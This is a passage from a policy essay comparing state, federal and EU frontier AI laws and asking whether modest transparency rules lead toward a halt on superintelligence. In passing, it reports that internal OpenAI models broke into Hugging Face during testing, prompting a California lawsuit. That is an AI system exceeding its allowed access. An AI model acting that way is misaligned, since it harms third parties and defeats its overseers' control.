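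Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower than Trump's order. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

California lawmakers are preparing bills to widen incident reporting and allow an emergency shutdown. This version would probably block the wider incident reporting. The emergency shutdown might survive because it is not obviously about transparency, audits or incident reports, though a developer would surely argue that it is blocked too.

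On November 19, Trahan outlined a different approach, "floor preemption," which would let states go further than the federal law but not do less. Both California bills would probably stand. Somebody would have to decide whether a given state law was more protective, which would be easy for a law with a shorter reporting deadline but harder for one that required fewer reports but larger fines.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes first. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

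### The case for one federal law

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which calls its approach "reverse federalism." Under the plan, Congress would adopt the common set of rules that states have tested in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, build on it, and pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks." States would keep control of other AI issues, such as the protection of young people and the electricity that data centers use.

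There are good reasons to prefer a federal regulator. The federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no state can match. Developers can also move a training run from one state to another far more easily than out of the country, which is why ControlAI and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill want national laws too.

The plan would add to what the states require. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Outside assessors would periodically examine developers' powerful in-house models and their progress toward recursive self-improvement, which governments know very little about.

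But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In effect, developers would only have to notify CAISI and wait. The plan's incident reports would also cover only deployed models, which would have left out the internal models that broke into Hugging Face six weeks later.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier models than for other uses of AI. OpenAI itself describes the three state laws as harmonized. They differ on deadlines and audits, but a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The complaint would be stronger if several states gained the power to shut down models and gave a developer conflicting orders.

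Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's plan, warns that developers might spend years under no working rules if Congress pre-empts state law before federal tests and assessors are ready. Congress can pre-empt state law in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to certify enough assessors and to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed way to measure either.

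Khan also points to undefined terms. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later the government had still not settled which incidents count. Courts could take as long to decide what "the same frontier safety risks" means, and until then nobody would know which parts of SB 53 were still law.

This warning has a precedent in Executive Order 14110. After Trump revoked the order, 16 months passed before even a voluntary substitute appeared. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had evaluated, say, its first ten models and an independent auditor had confirmed that the system worked. Trahan's floor would give similar protection, because stricter state laws would apply the whole time.

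Eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan would not have the power to refuse a deployment. Congress could pre-empt state law under either plan, but only Anthropic's would create something like a national licensing system in return.

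### The movement toward stricter rules

While Trump was trying to weaken state AI laws, several governments adopted stricter rules. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that follows California's and adds independent audits. More than seven months earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, so the threat of a lawsuit did not deter every state. The EU added two prohibitions to the AI Act in the same law that delayed the high-risk duties.

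California has also acted without a new statute. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. If the state wins, a judge could restrict how the company tests its models. General laws like these have no compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place. But enforcing them is slow, and so far the state has used them only after a loss of control.

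In November the Democrats also won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The new Congress will probably take up Trahan's floor. Casar also wants it to consider a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement.

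Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which is hard to reconcile with either proposal. A deadlock would leave the state laws standing, so the election improves SB 53's chances of surviving even if Congress passes nothing. The same deadlock would block a halt, which would need a new federal law.

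### Does legal form predict survival?

The table counts the days for which each measure had applied by December 5, 2026, or until its repeal.

| Measure | Legal form | Days in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | 448 | Trump revoked it |
| Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | Executive order | 359 | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing | Executive order | 186 | In force |
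| BIS reporting rule for large training runs | Agency rule | 0 | BIS never made it final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | 0 for most duties | BIS declined to enforce it and later removed most of it |
| Chip export controls of October 2022 | Agency rule | 1,520 | In force, with many changes |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | 338 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | 0 | Legislators narrowed it; starts January 1, 2027 |
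| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | State statute | 0 | Legislators replaced it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | 0 | Starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, original prohibitions | EU regulation | 671 | In force, with two additions |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | EU regulation | 490 | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | EU regulation | 0 | Legislators delayed them |

Legal form predicts how easily a government can undo a rule. Trump ended Biden's order with one signature, while the Omnibus required a Commission proposal and votes in Parliament and the Council, and took about eight months. But passing a statute doesn't guarantee that its rules will last, since Colorado's and New York's legislatures both weakened their own acts before anyone had to comply with them.

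Agency rules sometimes outlast the government that wrote them. The chip controls survived Biden's departure because Trump also wanted to limit China's access to computing power. The Diffusion Rule came from the same agency, but it also restricted sales to friendly countries, and The Washington Times (2025) reported vehement opposition from the semiconductor industry. Even the chip controls have loosened, for example on the H200 chip.

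A rule's durability seems to depend more on whether it had taken effect than on its form. Seven of the 13 measures had taken effect, and governments have since repealed only one of them, Biden's order. Of the other six, five were dropped, weakened or postponed, and the sixth, the Illinois law, is only a few months old. A future start date gives opponents time to lobby before any company has spent money on complying.

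Thirteen cases are far too few to establish this, and they aren't independent. Trump was involved in most of the American ones, and the three EU entries are parts of one law. Legislators also tend to give demanding rules a later start, so the rules that failed may have done so because they were demanding rather than because they started late. SB 53 may have had an easy first year because its sponsors had already removed the audits and the $10 million penalty. No government has yet kept a demanding limit on AI development in force against determined industry opposition, so the surviving rules are weak evidence of how long a halt would last.

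If the pattern holds, the drafters of a halt should leave as little time as possible between the vote and the start of enforcement. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start immediately, and any delay in writing the new rules would prolong it, so companies would want the new department to start work quickly. Opponents of the RAISE Act and the EU's high-risk duties, by contrast, could gain from every month of delay.

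## The case for calling these laws first steps, premise by premise

A law can survive for decades without leading to anything stricter. Anyone who calls today's AI rules first steps toward a halt is therefore making a prediction as well as describing the laws, and the prediction depends on four premises:

1. The laws perform functions that a halt would need.
2. Amending them is quicker than starting afresh.
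3. Passing modest rules makes stricter ones more likely.
4. Modest rules do not take the place of stricter ones or lend legitimacy to the race to superintelligence.

### Functions that a halt would need

Scher and colleagues want a full halt and have listed what governments could do today to prepare for one, so their list is a useful test of existing rules. The rules match several items. The list includes having AI companies share non-public information with officials, and California's large developers already send the state summaries of the risks from their in-house models. It includes export controls that keep up with the technology, and BIS can change its chip rules in a day. It also includes a government team to assess models, which the United States has in CAISI. But the list begins with finding out where the world's AI chips are, and none of the five sets of rules creates a general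 register of chips.

Most of this overlap concerns information. Officials now know more, but outside chip exports they still cannot make a developer wait before training. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the two laws are symbolic, useful at the margin, or groundwork, like a law against murder in a place that has no police yet. According to one reply, they establish large training runs as something to regulate and catastrophic risk as something to prevent, which will matter once outside auditors can tell whether a model is dangerous. This defense is fair, but a halt would need a much lower threshold than California's.

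A more serious doubt is that the same functions serve other aims equally well. A government trying to win the AI race would also want to know who was training what, and BIS proposed its 2024 reporting requirement partly for that reason. So the premise is true for information and for part of chip controls, but a law's current function is a poor guide to what it will lead to.

### The smallest amendments

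The table separates drafting changes, which leave a law's purpose intact, from the smallest change that would turn it into a halt measure.

| Rule | Drafting changes | Smallest change for a halt | What that would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cover in-house models expressly; add the data center and chips to the notice | Forbid training above 10^25 FLOP until the Commission consents, and lift the research exclusion for such runs | The Act regulates products and leaves research free |
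| California's SB 53 | Drop the revenue threshold; make near misses reportable | Require a state agency to approve the safety framework before training starts | The law requires disclosure but sets no standards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register models and planned runs as well as companies | Restore the ban on deploying dangerous models and extend it to training them | New York gave up that ban in favor of disclosure |
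| US chip export controls | Make foreign buyers promise to keep training runs below a ceiling | Require a license for large domestic purchases too | The controls protect an American lead |
| China's Interim Measures | Set pass marks for abilities such as self-copying | Delete the exclusion for research and in-house use, and require filing before large training runs | The Measures control public content and promote AI development |

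Some of this wording already exists and would be easy to restore. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to report certain incidents even if nobody was harmed, but legislators narrowed those categories to address opponents' concerns. Dropping the revenue threshold might divide the opposition, since three trade groups argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model.

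Legislators could also borrow from SB 1047, a stricter bill that State Senator Scott Wiener also wrote, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and a new state board could have changed by regulation which models the law covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the shutdown rule provoked debate about open-source development and that the customer checks raised worries about surveillance. But even SB 1047 did not require the state's approval before training, so legislators would have to write that requirement, the most important part of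 a halt amendment, from scratch.

That sentence would be short, but it would contradict the purpose of every one of these laws. The committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch," and Wiener has described its purpose as supporting innovation with "commonsense guardrails," according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. In the EU, the sentence could also face a legal challenge. The AI Act rests mainly on the Union's power to harmonize its internal market, and a company could argue that this power does not extend to a model nobody plans to sell.

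The export rules are an exception. BIS could add a ceiling on foreign buyers' training runs to its license conditions without Congress's approval, and the ceiling would fit the purpose of the controls. This might be the quickest amendment to make. But it would bind only foreign buyers, so it would widen the American lead rather than bring about a halt.

The best evidence that amending a law is quick comes from the EU, which added two prohibitions to the AI Act about nine months after Parliament asked for the first of them. But drafting is rarely the slow part. Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it passed because it required much less. Sanders and Casar have already drafted a complete ban, which a willing Congress could pass without amending any existing law.

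Existing institutions probably save more time than existing legal text. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) applied the group's licensing plan to the body now called CAISI. Although ControlAI wants sweeping new rules, it preferred building on a small testing body to creating a new agency.

Treaties offer weaker precedents for amendment. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, and have negotiated new treaties when new problems arose in space.

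### Whether modest rules lead to stricter ones

American drug regulation is the most encouraging precedent. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1962 Congress turned this notification system into a licensing system by requiring the agency's approval before sale, along with proof that the drug worked. The weaker law had already been useful, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used it to keep thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

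Other fields have moved more slowly or stalled:

| Field | Modest rule | Stricter rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | 1938: sale allowed after 60 days unless the FDA objects | 1962: approval required first | Succeeded after 24 years |
| World trade | 1947: General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | 1994: agreement creating the World Trade Organization | Succeeded after 47 years, through a new agreement that kept the old rules |
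| US chemicals | 1976: national inventory and advance notice of new chemicals | 1989: ban on most asbestos products | A court struck down most of the ban in 1991; regulators banned the one type still in use in 2024 |
| Nuclear tests | 1963: ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | 1996: ban on all tests | The 1996 treaty has never entered into force |

The chemicals case is a reason not to put much faith in registers. The United States had a list of tens of thousands of chemicals from the late 1970s, but the 1976 law set such a heavy burden of proof that regulators could not keep a ban on asbestos in force. Congress strengthened the law only in 2016.

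Progress can also be undone. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

In AI, supporters can cite a rapid sequence of state laws. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* that the law showed safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible," and urged New York to pass their RAISE Act. Illinois added independent audits ten months later. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

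Some opponents evidently believe in this mechanism too. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed SB 53, although it was much milder than SB 1047, because they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation." CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law. Two years after it passed, the state's highest court extended it from public works to private projects that need a permit, and builders now blame it for the housing shortage. Companies with money at stake took the risk of escalation seriously, which is some evidence for it, though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate.

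California and New York also provide evidence against the premise. California went from a strict bill in 2024 to a modest law, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 then gave New York's governor and the industry a milder text to copy in place of the release ban that Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) describes. This limited how strict New York's law became, whereas in Illinois SB 53 served as a minimum.

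Modest rules don't reliably win over moderate opponents either. In Lawfare, the law professor Peter Salib describes a puzzling pattern in which writers agree that catastrophic AI risks need targeted regulation, then oppose targeted bills, including the RAISE Act. State laws also provoked the campaign in Washington to pre-empt them.

In the American states, every later addition has made disclosure fuller or more reliable, but none has required developers to get permission. China's filing requirement is the only AI rule that has clearly moved from disclosure to permission. Officials turned it into an approval before launch without a new law, and they did not have to worry about industry lawsuits as an American regulator would.

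The historical cases suggest that a modest rule makes a stricter one easier to pass after a disaster. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the FDA's 1962 reform needed both public outcry and the groundwork of earlier laws. Advocates of a halt can't wait for the disaster they fear most, so they have to hope that a smaller one, such as the Hugging Face break-in, is alarming enough. They may not have decades either, since the FDA's 24 years would be far too slow on the timeline that Scher and colleagues fear.

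### Whether modest rules take the place of stricter ones

The Future of Life Institute has supported a modest law while still seeking a ban on superintelligence. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) applauded Newsom on the institute's behalf for signing SB 53. Later the same month, the institute issued a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement had more than 30,000 signatures by October 25, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an article that opposes the ban.

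The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, also registered support for SB 53. The group considers transparency part of the slowdown. Axios' *First look* quotes one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. The Assembly committee lists neither ControlAI nor MIRI among the bill's supporters or opponents.

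No leading campaigner for a halt appears to have called these laws a distraction. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, comes closest in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which objects to outside groups testing models. Alfour argues that such tests make sense only if the law forbids dangerous models, and that they draw money and people away from passing such a law. He also argues that they reverse the burden of proof by making outsiders show that a model is dangerous, instead of making the company show that it is safe.

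This criticism fits SB 53 fairly well. A California developer may go ahead unless the attorney general can prove that it broke the law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that if a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce that risk. But several commenters replied to Alfour that lawmakers need working tests before they can write rules that depend on them. ControlAI's own plan to build its regulator out of a testing institute supports their point. Alfour also knew of no company that an outside evaluation had forced to do anything, but the June order against Anthropic, which followed a report by Amazon's researchers, is at least a partial counterexample.

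Alfour would rather tell every lawmaker about the risk of extinction before considering compromises. Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (February 2026) reports that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. A critic in the comments counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among them and doubted that many treated AI takeover as a priority. The campaign shows that politicians will sign a direct warning about superintelligence, but not that modest laws made them less willing to sign one.

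The legislators who wrote the state laws have since asked for more. In February 2026, Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). On September 3, Sanders announced the proposed ban on superintelligence. A day later, Wiener and the main legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies for a pact to slow development until safety research caught up, which went beyond transparency but stopped short of a ban. The companies would negotiate the terms together and independent third parties would verify them, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), a release from Scott Wiener's office. In the letter, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that they did not see the pact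 as a replacement for action by states, Congress or international bodies.

Companies that support these laws want rules under which they can keep competing, rather than a step toward a halt. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalize what many leading developers already did, and that under it "developers can compete while ensuring they remain transparent." Meta called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A company that complies can also present itself as a regulated business, even if no official has judged its models safe.

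Newsom raised a related worry in his SB 1047 veto message, warning that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security." The warning applies more strongly to SB 53, which he later signed, because it has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and imposes far weaker duties.

*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems as an alternative to a ban. Castro is now president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), also by Castro, argues that safety research and testing should proceed alongside more capable AI, that the worst risks remain speculative, and that China would not stop if the United States did. Someone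 who accepts these arguments could support an audit law like Illinois's as a complete policy rather than a first step toward a halt.

The trade news site Forkast reports that all 20 members of the G20 took a similar position in early September, endorsing principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI and favor existing frameworks. Opponents of the agency ControlAI proposes could now cite both these principles and the existing laws as reasons not to create it.

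The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests how a modest rule can weaken the demand for a stricter one. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. AI rules could have the same effect if they prevented visible incidents, such as break-ins and false police tips, while companies kept building more capable models out of public view.

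There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made supporters of a halt relax. The danger is much greater when a modest federal law pre-empts state laws, because a state then can't pass a stricter law even if most of its voters want one. The premise is plausible for SB 53 as a state law, but it would probably be false if SB 53 became a national standard that overrode all others.

### If only some of the premises hold

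These premises matter to people deciding whether to support laws like SB 53 because they might lead to a halt. Wiener can defend SB 53 without them, since its transparency alone can make it worth having.

If the laws are useful but do not lead to stricter rules, a government that had already decided on a halt could still use them as parts of it. But campaigners would have little reason to work to pass more transparency laws, and it would be wrong to call the existing laws "first steps".

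If stricter rules follow only after a shock, campaigners should have the amendments ready beforehand. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had run into trouble in Congress before the thalidomide story broke in July 1962. Legislators then strengthened it, and it became law that October. A one-sentence amendment requiring approval before large training runs could pass as quickly after a serious AI incident, but only if someone had already decided which agency would give the approval and what it would test.

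The premise that amending an existing law is quicker than passing a new one matters least. If it is false, supporters of a halt can work on a new statute instead, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, and lose little except the existing definitions and agencies.

A modest law that displaces stricter ones could hinder a halt more than it helps, even if it performs every function well. Campaigners for a halt would have reason to oppose such a law, or at least any version that pre-empts state law. This possibility also helps explain why AI companies have disagreed about SB 53. Companies have reason to fight even a reporting duty if they expect modest rules to grow stricter, and to welcome it if they expect the rules to go no further.
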